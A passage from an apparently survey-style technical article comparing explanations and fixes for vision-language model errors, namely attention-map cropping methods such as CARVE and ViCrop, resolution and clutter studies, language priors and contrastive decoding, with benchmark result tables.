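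Combining layers could also lower scores. For LLaVA-1.5-7B on V*, layer 14 alone gave 63.4%, but layers 10 to 15 together gave 48.2%. The layers just before 14 apparently added more noise than information.

With layers 10 to 15, CARVE matched the plain model's accuracy exactly in six of the 16 combinations of model and benchmark, and it never scored lower. This is odd, because a method that replaces the image should lose some answers when its map is poor. The pattern would make sense if Ge and colleagues chose the share of pixels to keep separately for each setting, since keeping all of them gives back the original image. If they made that choice on the test questions, the reported gains are somewhat too high.

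The choice of token mattered less. On TextVQA, Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 80.7% with attention from the first generated tokens, 81.9% with the final one and 81.7% with a weighted sum over all of them. The largest difference was for LLaVA-1.5-7B on V*, where the same three settings gave 57.1%, 66.5% and 66.5%. A small effect on TextVQA is to be expected, because the first and last tokens of a one-word answer may be nearly the same.

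### Other benchmarks and newer models

If CARVE works by removing visual distractions, it should help less on questions that depend mainly on knowledge. On ScienceQA, Qwen2.5-VL-3B's accuracy rose from 75.1% to 75.6%, or nine more correct answers out of 2,017. On a sample of 1,000 DocVQA questions, the share of the same model's answers that exactly matched the reference rose from 49.7% to 61.7%. On ChartQA, that share rose by 3.2 points.

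Ge and colleagues interpret this as a gradient from perception to reasoning. The pattern holds for both Qwen models but not for LLaVA-1.5-13B, which gained 3.7 points on ScienceQA and only 2.2 on DocVQA. They attribute the exception to LLaVA-1.5 being too weak at reading documents for a better crop to help much. That is plausible, since its exact-match score on DocVQA started at only 14.0%, but this explanation doesn't account for why removing clutter should help the model with science questions.

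The researchers later ran CARVE on three newer models without adjusting any settings. On TextVQA, Qwen3-VL-2B rose from 79.9% to 84.2%, Qwen3-VL-4B from 81.8% to 86.7%, and Google's Gemma-3-27B from 58.9% to 60.2%. Qwen3-VL's gains of 4.3 and 4.9 points show that the benefit isn't limited to old or weak models. Gemma gained only 1.3 points, even though it had more room to improve.

### PromptCD's figures

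The PromptCD paper reports image results for the same four models and benchmarks as CARVE, and the numbers are almost identical. Both papers list 64 accuracy figures for the plain models and the three layer ranges. Of these, 61 match to one decimal place. The other three differ by 0.6 points or less, and in each case PromptCD's figure appears elsewhere in CARVE's results.

CARVE and PromptCD share six authors, including the first author of each paper. Two separate sets of runs would be very unlikely to agree as closely as their image results do, even with the same code, so PromptCD's image results are best treated as a second report of the CARVE experiments.

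### Comparing layers instead of prompts

Song and colleagues (CVPR 2026) also try to cancel irrelevant attention, but they compare two layers from a single run on the question instead of using a generic prompt.

They first examined LLaVA-1.5's attention when it was asked "What type of plane is this?" The answer was in a logo on the aircraft. Attention to the logo grew with depth and peaked near layer 20, but attention to the plane's tail section stayed high in every layer. To see whether this was typical, they took 1,000 TextVQA examples and marked by hand the relevant region and the irrelevant regions that drew high attention. On average, attention to the relevant regions rose with depth, while attention to the irrelevant ones stayed high throughout. Because they had chosen the irrelevant regions for their high attention, the finding is only that this attention persists from layer to layer.

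A pattern that stays the same across layers should disappear when one layer's map is subtracted from another's. Song and colleagues take a late layer, layer 28, as the reference. They then look for the earlier layer whose attention differs most from it, using the Hellinger distance:

H(P, Q) = (1/√2) √( Σ_j (√p_j − √q_j)² )

Here p_j and q_j are the weights that the two layers give to visual token j. The distance is 0 for identical maps and 1 for maps with no overlap. The method subtracts the earlier map from the late one, keeps the parts of the image where attention grew most, and gives them to the model together with the original image.

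The unrestricted search usually selected layer 2. Restricting it to layers where the model depends heavily on the image gave the best results. Song and colleagues had identified these layers by setting the visual tokens to zero at one layer at a time.

On seven benchmarks, the method raised average accuracy from 56.3% to 59.2% for LLaVA-1.5, from 66.2% to 68.7% for its successor LLaVA-Next, and from 75.2% to 77.7% for Qwen2.5-VL. On TextVQA, the gains were 2.7, 3.8 and 1.9 points. ViCrop came close on Qwen2.5-VL, with an average of 77.3%. The method's gains are much smaller than CARVE's, but they come from a broader set of questions and, for Qwen, a much stronger starting point.

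The experiment with zeroed tokens also casts some doubt on the claim that scattered attention causes errors. Removing the visual information after about layers 18 to 20 hardly changed the models' accuracy, except for a late dip in some models, such as LLaVA-1.5 at layer 29. By that depth, the models had apparently taken most of what they needed from the image. CARVE reads its maps from layers 20 to 25. Those maps can still point well to the relevant region, but scatter in them probably didn't make the first answer wrong.

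### Related methods and independent tests

Several other groups published ways of cancelling generic attention in 2026. In *Beyond Static Cropping*, Zhu, Hu and colleagues (2026) run the model on otherwise identical prompts with and without the question. They subtract the attention map made without the question from the one made with it, set negative values to zero, and crop the image around what remains. For each question, they use the layer where the difference is largest. That layer tended to be in the middle of the model for POPE's simple questions about whether an object is present. For A-OKVQA, which requires more reasoning, the differences were spread over later layers. If the paper is right, no fixed range such as CARVE's layers 20 to 25 will suit every question.

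Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *R³Sieve*, argue that generic attention consists of several spatial patterns, so a single generic map can't capture it. They collect a map for every token of the generic prompt and remove from the question's maps whatever a combination of those generic maps can reproduce. With crops of the same total area, this gave more accurate answers on V* with Qwen3-VL-4B than either a ratio or a subtraction. However, the step contributes little to their complete system, where removing it lowered accuracy from 95.3% to 93.7%, a difference of three questions.

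The best independent check on CARVE comes from Fu and colleagues, who wrote their own version of it while developing a competing method, WhereBits. On everyday photographs, the brightest point of CARVE's map fell on the right object 50.5% of the time, compared with 22.1% for average attention without contrast, so the contrast does make the maps better at locating objects. ViCrop's ratio, averaged over all layers, reached 66.4%.

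Fu and colleagues then used the maps to choose crops, with the same cropping rule for every method. On TextVQA, CARVE's map raised the average accuracy of four models from 56.4% to 64.1%, the best result of any map they tried. Crops from uncontrasted attention reached 63.2%, so most of that gain didn't depend on the contrast. On V*, CARVE's map raised the average over five models from 44.2% to 48.7%. When they ran CARVE's full procedure on V* and let the models write out their answers, accuracy rose by about two points at most.

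These V* gains are much smaller than the one Ge and colleagues report. They report that LLaVA-1.5-7B's accuracy rose from 38.7% to 66.5%, while in Fu and colleagues' tests, WhereBits crops raised it from 47.1% to 53.7%. *Head-Aware Visual Cropping* (2026), which selects attention heads and combines several signals to place the crop, reports a similarly small gain for LLaVA-1.5 on V*, from 42.9% to 49.7%. Its method also outperformed every version of ViCrop in that test. None of the cropping methods tested improved V* accuracy on InstructBLIP, an older model.

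The results agree much more closely on TextVQA. *Head-Aware Visual Cropping* reports a rise from 46.9% to 57.6% for LLaVA-1.5, almost the same as CARVE's rise from 47.8% to 58.2%. A gain of about ten points for LLaVA-1.5 on reading text therefore looks reliable, but no one else's tests of these methods have yet shown the 28-point gain on V*.

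## The view that models look in the right place but see too little detail

Zhang and colleagues argue that a model that misreads a small sign has usually found the sign but can't make out the letters, rather than failed to find it. They designed ViCrop around this diagnosis. If they are right, the contrast between two prompts only locates the evidence, and enlarging that part of the image corrects the error.

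### Accuracy and the size of the answer

They tested this on TextVQA, because text is hard to guess from the rest of a photograph. They marked the box around each answer by hand and dropped questions with more than one possible location, such as a question about a drink when the photograph shows two different cans. They then sorted the remaining 4,370 questions by how much of the image the box covered. The answer took up less than 0.5% of the image in 773 questions (small), between 0.5% and 5% in 2,411 (medium), and at least 5% in 1,186 (large). LLaVA-1.5 divides an image into 576 visual tokens, so a small answer covers less than the area of three tokens.

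Each model answered every question twice, first with only the original image and then with the original plus the smallest square crop that contained the answer, resized to the model's input size. The table gives accuracy in percent without and with this crop. All five models are old by now, and the most recent, GPT-4o, dates from 2024.

| Model | Small | Medium | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP-2 | 12.13 → 55.76 | 19.57 → 52.02 | 36.32 → 45.73 |
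| InstructBLIP | 21.79 → 69.60 | 30.58 → 61.56 | 45.30 → 53.39 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 39.38 → 69.95 | 47.74 → 65.36 | 50.65 → 56.96 |
| Qwen-VL | 56.42 → 70.35 | 65.09 → 75.49 | 68.60 → 71.05 |
| GPT-4o | 65.76 → 75.63 | 72.81 → 81.32 | 69.17 → 71.72 |

Without the crop, every model did worse on small answers than on large ones. Photographs with small text may also be blurrier or come with harder questions, so this gap alone doesn't prove that size matters. Testing each question with and without the crop controls for those differences. The gains were largest where the text was smallest. LLaVA-1.5 gained 31 points on small answers and 6 on large ones. With the crop, three of the five models did best on the small group, so its questions can't have been much harder in other ways.

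This is good evidence that a close view of the answer corrects many errors, but weaker evidence that size is the reason. The crop also removes most of the surrounding clutter and shows the model which text to read, because the researchers drew the box around the answer itself. A model could get many of these questions right by reading whatever fills the second image.

The size of the effect also depends on the details of the test. In an earlier version with BLIP-2, Zhang and colleagues classified 2,822 questions as small, and the crop raised accuracy on them from 19.9% to only 32.1%.

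In *Exploring Perceptual Limitation of Multimodal Large Language Models*, a controlled study by some of the same researchers, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2024) separated the possible causes better by changing one factor at a time. Smaller object size, poorer image quality, visual distractors and the object's position in the image each lowered accuracy independently.

### The attention ratio

To check whether the models had located the answer, Zhang and colleagues used relative attention, the ratio of the question's map to the generic one. They compared the total inside the answer box with the average total for all boxes of the same size:

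attention ratio = Σ_{i in B} R_i / mean over B′ of (Σ_{i in B′} R_i)

Here R_i is the relative attention of visual token i, B is the answer box, and B′ stands for each possible position of a box that size. In the earlier four-region example, the shop sign's relative attention is 3.00 and the average over all four regions is 1.29, so the sign's attention ratio is about 2.3.

Zhang and colleagues interpret the ratio using Markov's inequality, which implies that if totals can't be negative, at most 1/r of the boxes can have totals at least r times the average. If the answer box has a ratio of 5, at most a fifth of the boxes can match or exceed it. With a ratio of 1.2, as many as 83% could, so a ratio only slightly above 1 means little.

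They computed the ratio at every layer of four models (all those in the table except GPT-4o) and averaged it over the questions. It was significantly above 1 in most layers, and about as high for wrong answers as for right ones. If the models had mostly failed by attending to the wrong part of the image, the ratio should have been clearly lower for wrong answers.

The same pattern appears in newer studies. Liu, Chen and colleagues found that deep layers in models from the LLaVA, Qwen, Gemma and InternVL families attend more to the evidence than to the rest of the image, whether or not the model answers correctly. *Rethinking Latent Visual Reasoning* (2026) compares attention on the target with attention on background windows of the same area. Its curves for right and wrong answers stay close together, and the curve for wrong answers is sometimes higher.

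These are all averages, and an average can hide many misses. If the ratio is 6 on three images and 0.5 on seven others, the average is 2.15, even though the model favoured the right box on only three of the ten.

Individual cases support this view less well. *Where Reliability Lives in Vision-Language Models* (2026) examines 100 errors by LLaVA-1.5 on the version of POPE whose absent objects are the most plausible. Attention was tightly focused on the relevant object in only about 15 of them. However, tight focus is a strict standard, and there is no right place to look when the object is absent.

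### ViCrop with three kinds of map

If the model already knows where the evidence is, its own internal signals should be good enough to place a crop. Zhang and colleagues tried three kinds of map for this. One was relative attention. Another was gradient-weighted attention, a successor to the att-CROP map, which needs no generic prompt. The model starts to answer the question once, and the software takes the probability p of the most probable first token. With v = log p, the score of visual token i is

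G_i = A_i × max(0, ∂v/∂A_i)

where A_i is its attention weight. An attention sink has a large A_i, but if more attention to it wouldn't make the answer more probable, its score is zero. One possible weakness is that v refers to the model's own first answer, even when that answer is wrong. This may do little harm in reading tasks, because a misreading such as "ama" for "moma" comes from the right sign anyway.

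The third map uses no attention weights. It measures how strongly each pixel affects v, and then applies an edge filter, as att-CROP did.

The table gives accuracy in percent with each map.

| Model and map | TextVQA | V* | POPE | A-OKVQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5, no crop | 47.80 | 42.41 | 85.27 | 59.01 |
| Relative attention | 55.17 | 62.30 | 87.25 | 60.66 |
| Gradient-weighted attention | 56.06 | 57.07 | 87.03 | 59.94 |
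| Pixel gradient | 51.67 | 46.07 | 86.06 | 59.92 |
| InstructBLIP, no crop | 33.48 | 35.60 | 84.89 | 60.06 |
| Relative attention | 45.44 | 42.41 | 86.64 | 61.28 |
| Gradient-weighted attention | 45.71 | 37.70 | 86.99 | 61.77 |
| Pixel gradient | 42.23 | 37.17 | 86.84 | 61.60 |

The gains were largest on TextVQA and V*, which ask about small details. On GQA and VQAv2, general benchmarks with mostly large objects, relative attention changed accuracy by less than one point for both models. Neither relative attention nor the gradient-weighted map was clearly better. For LLaVA-1.5, the gradient-weighted map scored 0.9 points higher on TextVQA but led to ten fewer correct answers on V*. So a generic prompt is not the only way to filter out irrelevant attention.

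Zhang and colleagues also used outside tools to choose the crop for LLaVA-1.5 on TextVQA. One version used CLIP to find the part of the image that best matched the question. Two others used CLIP to pick among regions proposed by an object detector or a segmentation program. Accuracy was between 48.6% and 49.4%, barely above the 47.8% without a crop. The model's own signals were much better than these tools at finding the text.

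The V* results support the diagnosis less well. Much of LLaVA-1.5's gain there came from mapping the image block by block. Relative attention raised its accuracy from 42.41% to 62.30% with the blocks, but only to 47.64% without them. When the whole image is shrunk to 336 by 336 pixels, a small object can practically disappear, leaving the model nothing to attend to. Too little detail can therefore prevent the model from locating an object as well as from reading it. The blocks don't always help, however, and they lowered InstructBLIP's accuracy with the gradient-weighted map from 42.41% to 37.70%.

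If a lack of detail is the main problem, models that accept larger images should benefit less from cropping. With relative attention, LLaVA-1.5 gained 7.4 points on TextVQA and 19.9 on V*, while LLaVA-NeXT, which accepts larger images, gained 3.5 and 3.7.

ViCrop helps little with counting or relations between objects. It makes a single crop, and a question such as whether a bicycle is to the left of a motorcycle requires seeing both objects and their positions.

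### Clutter or size

Cropping removes background clutter and enlarges the target, and the theories behind CARVE and ViCrop differ on which effect matters more. If clutter is the main problem, as in CARVE's theory, hiding the background should help even when the target stays small. ViCrop's theory is that the main problem is too little detail, in which case enlarging the target should help even with the background still visible.

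Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *HiDe*, tested image enlargement and background masking on V* with newer models. Enlarging the whole image gave Qwen2.5-VL and InternVL3 no consistent gain and sometimes lowered accuracy on questions about several objects. When the researchers kept the resolution fixed and masked more and more of the background, Qwen2.5-VL's accuracy rose steadily. They conclude that background interference matters more than object size.

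Enlarging the whole image, though, also gives the model more visual tokens to search, so it doesn't isolate the effect of size. Ge, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What Does a Zoom Actually Add?*, avoid this problem by changing only the target region. They collected 2,753 cases in which Qwen2.5-VL, Qwen3-VL or InternVL3 answered wrongly from the full image but correctly after also receiving a sharp crop of the known target. They then tried simpler kinds of help on the same cases. As a control, they applied the same help to a random region of equal size.

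The table gives the range across the three models for V* and ZoomBench, another benchmark of small details. In these cases, the model first received an image with at most half the original pixels.

| What the model receives | Errors corrected | With a random region |
|---|---|---|
| Full image, plus the target's visual tokens a second time | 4–9% | 1–4% |
| Full image with the background masked | 23–38% | 9–15% |
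| Full image, plus a crop at the size already seen | 20–27% | 2–4% |
| Full image, plus the same crop enlarged | 65–74% | 1–2% |

The researchers made the enlarged crop from the shrunken image, so it was blurry and contained no detail that the model hadn't already received. Yet it corrected about two-thirds or more of the errors. The main benefit came from spreading the same pixels over more visual tokens. The models did see too little detail, but often because they had too few tokens for the target rather than too few pixels.

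Some errors did require new pixels. They made up 23% of the corrected errors on V* and 50% on TextVQA when the first image had about 1/17 of the original's pixels. When it had a quarter of the original's pixels, the shares fell to 12% and 23%. These are upper limits, because stronger enlargement corrected some of these errors too. Enlargement helped with objects up to about 6 to 12 times per side, and with text up to about 4 times.

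Image size also helps explain the disagreement with Liu, Hu and colleagues. Ge, Li and colleagues find that when the first image is close to its original resolution, removing the background or reusing the target's existing tokens is enough to correct most V* errors. Enlargement matters more when the image has been shrunk a lot. An average V* image has about 31 times as many pixels as LLaVA-1.5's input, which may be why crops helped that model so much. Liu, Hu and colleagues allowed Qwen2.5-VL up to 16,384 visual tokens, more than enough for an average V* image at its original size.

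The same two problems affect the newest models. Shi, Gan and Jiang (2026), in *Why VLMs Miss Small Objects, and When Zooming In Is Safe*, tested 12 models, including GPT-6.1, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4, on finding every copy of a small target. They describe visibility by the number of visual tokens that the target spans on each side:

S = m s / t

Here m is the target's width in the original image and t is the width of one token, both in pixels, and s is the scale after resizing. In one architectural drawing of 11,236 by 7,698 pixels, the symbols were 74 pixels wide. They shrank to about 13 pixels in a model with 32-pixel tokens, so S was only 0.40.

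Gemini 3.8 lets users change the number of tokens without changing the pixels, which allows a direct test of the effect of token count. At its three settings, it found 44%, 54% and 71% of targets 8 pixels wide. The amount of image to search also mattered. When Shi and colleagues sent GPT-5.6 eight tiles of a drawing in one request instead of one by one, the share of targets it found fell from 77% to 47%, even though the targets were the same size. Better models needed fewer tokens per object and could search more at once, but a large enough image still exceeds what any of them can process in full detail.

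### How often newer models find the target

Ge, Li and colleagues supplied the correct region, so the results above don't show how often a model finds the target without help. When they asked the models to state the region themselves, on images with about 17 times fewer pixels, the stated box covered the target's centre for only 19% to 62% of questions. With these boxes, 33% to 78% of the errors that a correct crop had fixed remained, whatever kind of help followed. A stated box differs from an attention map, so this doesn't directly contradict the attention ratio. But at low resolution, finding the region was the larger obstacle for these models.

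Liu, Hu and colleagues measured ViCrop's crops themselves. With Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the crop contained on average 78% of the target's area on V* questions about one object's attributes, but only 47% on questions about how objects are placed. The target also filled less than 3% of the crop, which left plenty of background. Accuracy followed the same division:

| Model | Attribute questions | Spatial questions | All of V* |
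|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3-8B | 81.7 → 88.7 | 78.9 → 75.0 | 80.6 → 83.3 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 80.9 → 81.7 | 61.8 → 65.8 | 73.3 → 75.4 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 80.9 → 89.6 | 76.3 → 71.1 | 79.1 → 82.2 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 87.8 → 90.4 | 88.1 → 85.5 | 87.9 → 88.5 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 87.0 → 89.6 | 78.9 → 75.0 | 83.8 → 83.8 |

ViCrop improved every model on attribute questions but made all except the smallest worse on spatial questions. In *LookWise*, Shen, Huang and colleagues (2026) reran the method on Qwen2.5-VL-3B, which scored 75.9% on V* with and without it. They also give an example of a crop misleading the model. Asked what the signs in a street scene prohibited, it correctly answered "speeding" from the full image, but answered "slow down" after a crop enlarged those words.

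The evidence is mixed on whether better-placed attention goes with correct answers. *LOCUS* (2026) reports that Qwen3-VL-4B-Thinking located the target better on the V* attribute questions it got right, contrary to what Zhang and colleagues found in older models. In *Mind's Eye* (2026), attention to the correct option on visual puzzles correlated modestly with accuracy (r = 0.34). *Visuals Lie, Consistency Speaks* (2026) finds almost no correlation between the spatial pattern of attention and correctness in LLaVA-1.5, PaliGemma and Qwen2-VL. That result also counts somewhat against the clutter theory, which predicts that scattered attention goes with errors.

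The findings conflict partly because the studies measure attention differently. Zhang and colleagues divided by generic attention before computing their ratio, so the ratio can be high even when the raw map is brightest on irrelevant sinks. The choice of token also matters. *ActiveScope* (Wang, Bi and colleagues, 2026) used Qwen3-VL's attention at the first answer token to locate targets in V* and found only 36% of them, or 26% on spatial questions. Conspicuous distractors were a major cause of the misses. Masking a wrongly chosen region and running the model again worked better than moving on to the next brightest region.

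When Wang and colleagues instead used attention from the words in the question that name the objects, the share of targets found rose to 66%. Liu, Hu and colleagues made a similar change and also altered the crop, reaching 92.1% accuracy on V* with Qwen2.5-VL-7B, compared with 82.2% for ViCrop. The models' attention often did contain the target's location, but attention from the first answer token was a poor way to find it, especially when the question involved several objects.

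## The view that hallucination comes from language expectations

Cropping can only correct errors that come from failing to find the evidence or misreading it. Some researchers think many errors arise later, when the model has the visual information but its answer follows what usually accompanies such a scene, or what the language model learned from text. Researchers call these expectations language priors. If a language prior turns the pirate's eagle into a "parrot", a better attention map will highlight the bird on the pirate's shoulder, but the model may already have been attending to it, so the answer could stay the same. The natural remedy is to change how the model chooses its words.

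### Attention on the evidence

*Seeing but Not Believing*, by Liu, Chen and colleagues, is named for this problem. Using VisualCoT, a collection of questions for which people have marked the evidence in each image, they found that deep layers favour the evidence whether the answer is right or wrong. Their examples of failures include a model that refused to answer although the answer was visible, and one that gave only part of the answer.

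A high attention weight shows that the model drew on a region, but it doesn't show that the region's vectors were detailed enough to read. These results therefore fit a lack of detail about as well as a language prior. Telling these explanations apart requires checking what information the model has.

### Information that the answer doesn't use

Vo and colleagues ran such a check on LLaVA-OneVision-S, whose language model has only half a billion parameters. They generated 6,594 images of mammals with four or five legs. They trained a simple classifier on the model's internal vectors to tell the two groups apart, and compared its accuracy with that of the model's own answers. They used drawings of four or five rectangles as a control, since a drawing has no expected number of rectangles. Guessing would score 50%.

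| Accuracy in percent | Animals | Animals, cropped to the legs | Rectangles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier on the image encoder's output | 95.3 | 96.0 | 99.4 |
| Classifier on the language model's last layer | 89.1 | 95.4 | 100.0 |
| The model's own answers | 49.7 | 42.0 | 65.5 |

The model answered "four" for 99.4% of the five-legged animals, even though the difference between four and five legs was still present in the last layer. This is better evidence than an attention map because it shows that the information reached the end of the network.

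However, the model also scored 34.5 points below the last-layer classifier on rectangles, where it had no familiar number to fall back on, compared with 39.4 points below on animals. So most of the animal gap could come from a general difficulty in turning a count into an answer, with the expectation mainly determining which wrong number the model gives. The classifier also had thousands of training examples, and it may have used traces of image editing, since the five-legged animals went through an extra editing step.

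Resizing the altered images of familiar things between 384 and 1,152 pixels made little difference to the accuracy of the larger models in the same study. Writing the subject's name above the picture, such as "Adidas" above a four-striped logo, lowered accuracy by 4.5 points. The name adds no visual evidence about the number of stripes, so this drop is hard to explain except by expectation. Telling the models to ignore prior knowledge raised accuracy by only 1.9 points, and asking them to check their answers raised it by 2.7.

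In models that reason before answering, accuracy on some of the questions rose to about 40% as the amount of reasoning increased, then fell. *Seeing is Believing* (2026), a benchmark paper, cites evidence that long chains of reasoning reduce attention to the image and increase hallucination, which may explain the drop.

### How often expectation overrides a correct reading

*When Words Speak Louder than Images* (Fang, Chen and colleagues, September 2026) comes closer to measuring how common the problem is. It tests five models on filling in a missing word in a caption. In one photograph, women are playing soccer on a beach while men play volleyball. The caption reads "Some women are playing __ on the beach", and a model that sees only the text tends to choose "volleyball".

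The researchers also asked yes-or-no questions about each image. For this one, they asked:

- whether anyone was playing soccer
- whether the women were the ones playing it
- whether the women were playing volleyball instead

A case counted as biased if the model kept its wrong text-only answer after receiving the image. In biased cases, the four models in this comparison scored 64% to 93% on the first two kinds of question but only 16% to 30% on the third. When the models had corrected their text-only answer after receiving the image, they scored 53% to 61% on the third kind.

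The models often recognised the right activity but failed to reject the wrong one. This failure to use the image fully happened before the final choice of word. A tendency to answer "yes" could also explain part of the pattern, because the correct answer was "yes" to the first two kinds of question and "no" to the third.

To isolate the final step, Fang and colleagues looked only at cases where a model had answered every question about the image correctly. They measured the strength of the prior by

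prior = P(text-only guess) / [P(text-only guess) + P(correct word)]

with both probabilities computed without the image. A score of 0.99 means that the wrong guess was 99 times as likely as the correct word. Above this level, the five models still completed between 89.9% and 95.6% of captions correctly. Below it, they completed between 92.6% and 98.3% correctly.

Accuracy was lower with the stronger prior in all five models, by 1.8 to 7.8 points. Each drop on its own could be due to chance, and one of the comparison groups had only 43 cases. Even if the effect is real, a model that had passed every check usually produced the right word. This counts against the strongest version of the view, in which models routinely identify what is in the image correctly and then output something else.

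The researchers did find individual cases where language expectations seemed to influence the answer. They changed captions slightly, such as from "holding up to her" to "holding in front of her", to weaken the expectation while keeping the visual facts the same. This could change the word the model chose to fill the blank. They selected these cases to show that the effect exists, so the examples don't show how common it is.

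It is also unclear whether better models have less of this problem. Fang and colleagues found language bias harder to observe in stronger models, but Vo and colleagues found that larger versions of two open models, Pixtral and Qwen2.5-VL, tended to give the expected wrong answer more often. The tasks may explain the difference. A larger model has probably learned more about flags and logos, which is a disadvantage when someone has altered them. With ordinary photographs, it has more chances to benefit from better vision.

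*Seeing is Believing* points out another problem with such comparisons. Most benchmarks don't account for differences in models' expectations, so a model could score well on an image of a five-legged dog because it only weakly expects dogs to have four legs, not because it uses the image better. Vankadaru and DuTell's check, described earlier, avoids this by first testing each model's expectations without the image.

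### Where the expectation enters

Two other papers from 2026 look for language priors inside the model or in its output probabilities. *NoLan* (2026) compares the probabilities a model gives to possible answers with and without the image. On POPE, the two sets of probabilities diverged by an average of 1.20 when the model didn't hallucinate and 0.46 when it did, so hallucinated answers depended less on the image. But an object too small to recognise would also reduce the image's effect on the answer, so the result doesn't show whether the prior was too strong or the visual evidence too weak.

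*FADE* (2026) traces the priors to the feed-forward networks, the parts of each layer that process every position separately after attention has brought in information from other positions. According to the paper, attention steadily gathers visual evidence, but the feed-forward networks in layers 16 to 22 add expectations that can override it. To counter this, *FADE* weakens the output of those networks. If this account is correct, an error can arise in a layer whose attention map points to the right place.

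Language priors contain much of the model's knowledge, so weakening them has a drawback. *Seeing is Believing* cites work by Han and colleagues in which priors helped with high-level reasoning but hurt performance on questions that depend on perception. A good remedy would have to reduce the priors mainly where they conflict with the image.

### Contrastive decoding

Contrastive decoding tries to do this by running the model on two inputs. The positive input is the one the user cares about. The negative input is supposed to produce the same expectations with less of the evidence. In the form that Bi and colleagues use in the text-only half of PromptCD, each candidate word w receives the score

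score(w) = log P(w | positive) − γ log P(w | negative)

where γ sets the strength of the contrast. A word stays in the running only if

P(w | positive) ≥ β × max_v P(v | positive)

The maximum is over all words v in the vocabulary, and β is a number between 0 and 1. This second rule is the plausibility cut-off. A softmax turns the scores of the remaining words back into probabilities, and the model uses these probabilities to choose the next word.

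In an example with made-up numbers, the model's input is the picture of the pirate with an eagle, and the negative input is a blurred copy. With γ = 1, the score is the logarithm of the ratio of the two probabilities.

| Word | Clear image | Blurred image | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parrot | 0.50 | 0.80 | log(0.50 / 0.80) = −0.47 |
| Eagle | 0.40 | 0.10 | log(0.40 / 0.10) = 1.39 |

Ordinary decoding would pick "parrot", but the contrast picks "eagle" because that is the word that became more likely when the picture was clear. If these are the only two candidates, the contrast gives "eagle" a probability of about 86%.

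The cut-off prevents absurd results. Suppose "teapot" has a probability of 0.001 with the clear image and 0.00001 with the blurred one. Its ratio is 100 and its score is 4.61, so without the cut-off it would rank above both bird names. With β = 0.1, a word needs a probability of at least 0.05 with the clear image, so "teapot" is excluded.

The method depends on the negative input favoring the hallucinated word over the correct one. If the blurred image made "parrot" and "eagle" equally likely, subtracting its scores would leave "parrot" ahead. The main variants differ in how they produce the negative input.

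### What the variants use as the negative input

The first of these variants uses a distorted image. Leng, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating Object Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models through Visual Contrastive Decoding*, added random noise to a picture of a black banana. As the noise increased, the model gave less probability to "black" and more to "yellow" and "green". Noise also made models more likely to invent common objects and objects that often appear with those in the picture, another error the negative input is meant to bring out.

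Their formula looks slightly different. It uses logits, the raw scores that softmax converts to probabilities:

(1 + α) logit(w | clear) − α logit(w | distorted)

Dividing by 1 + α gives the earlier formula with γ = α / (1 + α), apart from a constant that is the same for every word. Their usual setting of α = 1 gives γ = 0.5. Both versions pick the same top word, but the version with α widens the differences between scores, which affects the output when the software samples words at random.

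Instruction contrastive decoding keeps the image and changes the text. In *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models with Instruction Contrastive Decoding*, Wang, Pan and colleagues (2024) put a phrase such as "You are a confused object detector" before the instruction. This made InstructBLIP invent more objects, but so did prefixes meant to increase the model's confidence, so the effect may come from disturbing the instruction rather than from the idea of confusion. On the hardest version of POPE, using COCO images, the method raised InstructBLIP's accuracy from 75.8% to 80.9%, compared with 79.6% for the method that distorts the image.

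A third option is a different but similar image. Manevich and Tsarfaty (2025), in *Making LVLMs Look Twice*, give the example of a question about whether a banana is ripe. If the user's photograph shows an unripe banana, a picture of a ripe one is a good negative input, a ripe pear is a weaker one, and a bus is useless. Their score is

log[P(w | image) − α P(w | similar image)]

Subtracting inside the logarithm can never raise a word's score above its original value, so a word like "teapot" stays near the bottom without needing a cut-off. In the pirate example with α = 0.5, "parrot" gets 0.50 − 0.40 = 0.10 before the logarithm and "eagle" gets 0.40 − 0.05 = 0.35.

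The method was tested on NaturalBench, which pairs similar images and asks two questions about each pair. A model gets credit only if it answers both questions correctly for both images.

| Model | No contrast | Image with a similar caption | Paired image from the benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL | 30.8% | 31.3% | 46.6% |
| LLaVA-OneVision | 28.2% | 31.6% | 56.1% |
| Llama 3.2 | 21.1% | 22.4% | 29.2% |

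The last column overstates what the method could do in ordinary use. The benchmark's questions have different answers for the two images in a pair, so penalising the answer for one image reveals something about the answer for the other. The middle column is more realistic because the software finds the second image by comparing captions that the model writes. The gains in that column are between 0.5 and 3.4 points. A small classifier trained to choose the image did better for LLaVA-OneVision, reaching 38.4%.

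### Whether the correction points the right way

The most informative recent test is in *CONCOR* (Chen, Li and colleagues, November 2026), which measured the correction itself and so avoids doubts about whether gains on POPE are real. The researchers wrote five-option questions about the objects in 2,000 photographs and compared the scores of true and false objects at the first word of the answer, without a plausibility cut-off.

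For each object, they computed how much its logit rose when the negative input was replaced by the real one, and called this Δ. Contrastive decoding changes the lead of a true object over a false one by

α (Δ_true − Δ_false)

so it helps only if Δ is larger for the true object. The table gives results for LLaVA-1.5-7B on questions with one correct option. The second column is the share of questions on which the average correction favoured the true object.

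| Method | Favours the true object | Accuracy, α = 1 | Accuracy, α = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No contrast | – | 71.1% | 71.1% |
| Distorted image | 41.6% | 69.2% | 63.3% |
| Disturbing instruction | 93.6% | 77.5% | 83.2% |
| SID | 74.7% | 81.5% | 77.2% |
| AvisC | 98.3% | 83.1% | 87.2% |

SID and AvisC alter the visual tokens based on their relevance or the attention they receive. The distorted-image method, which started this line of work, corrected 62 answers but spoiled 100. Tripling its strength made the results worse, as one would expect if the correction usually points the wrong way. SID corrected the most answers, 288, but spoiled 81, while AvisC spoiled only 15.

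The disturbing instruction did well here but poorly on the 13-billion-parameter version of InstructBLIP, even though Wang, Pan and colleagues developed the method with InstructBLIP in mind. It favoured the true object on only 5.6% of questions, and accuracy fell from 21.8% to 12.8%. A negative input that brings out the right errors in one model can therefore fail in another.

AvisC and SID produced larger average corrections than the other two methods in all eight combinations of model and question type. Both are versions of contrastive decoding that also use the model's internal information about its visual tokens. Attributing hallucination to language priors is therefore compatible with considering attention.

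### Stubborn knowledge

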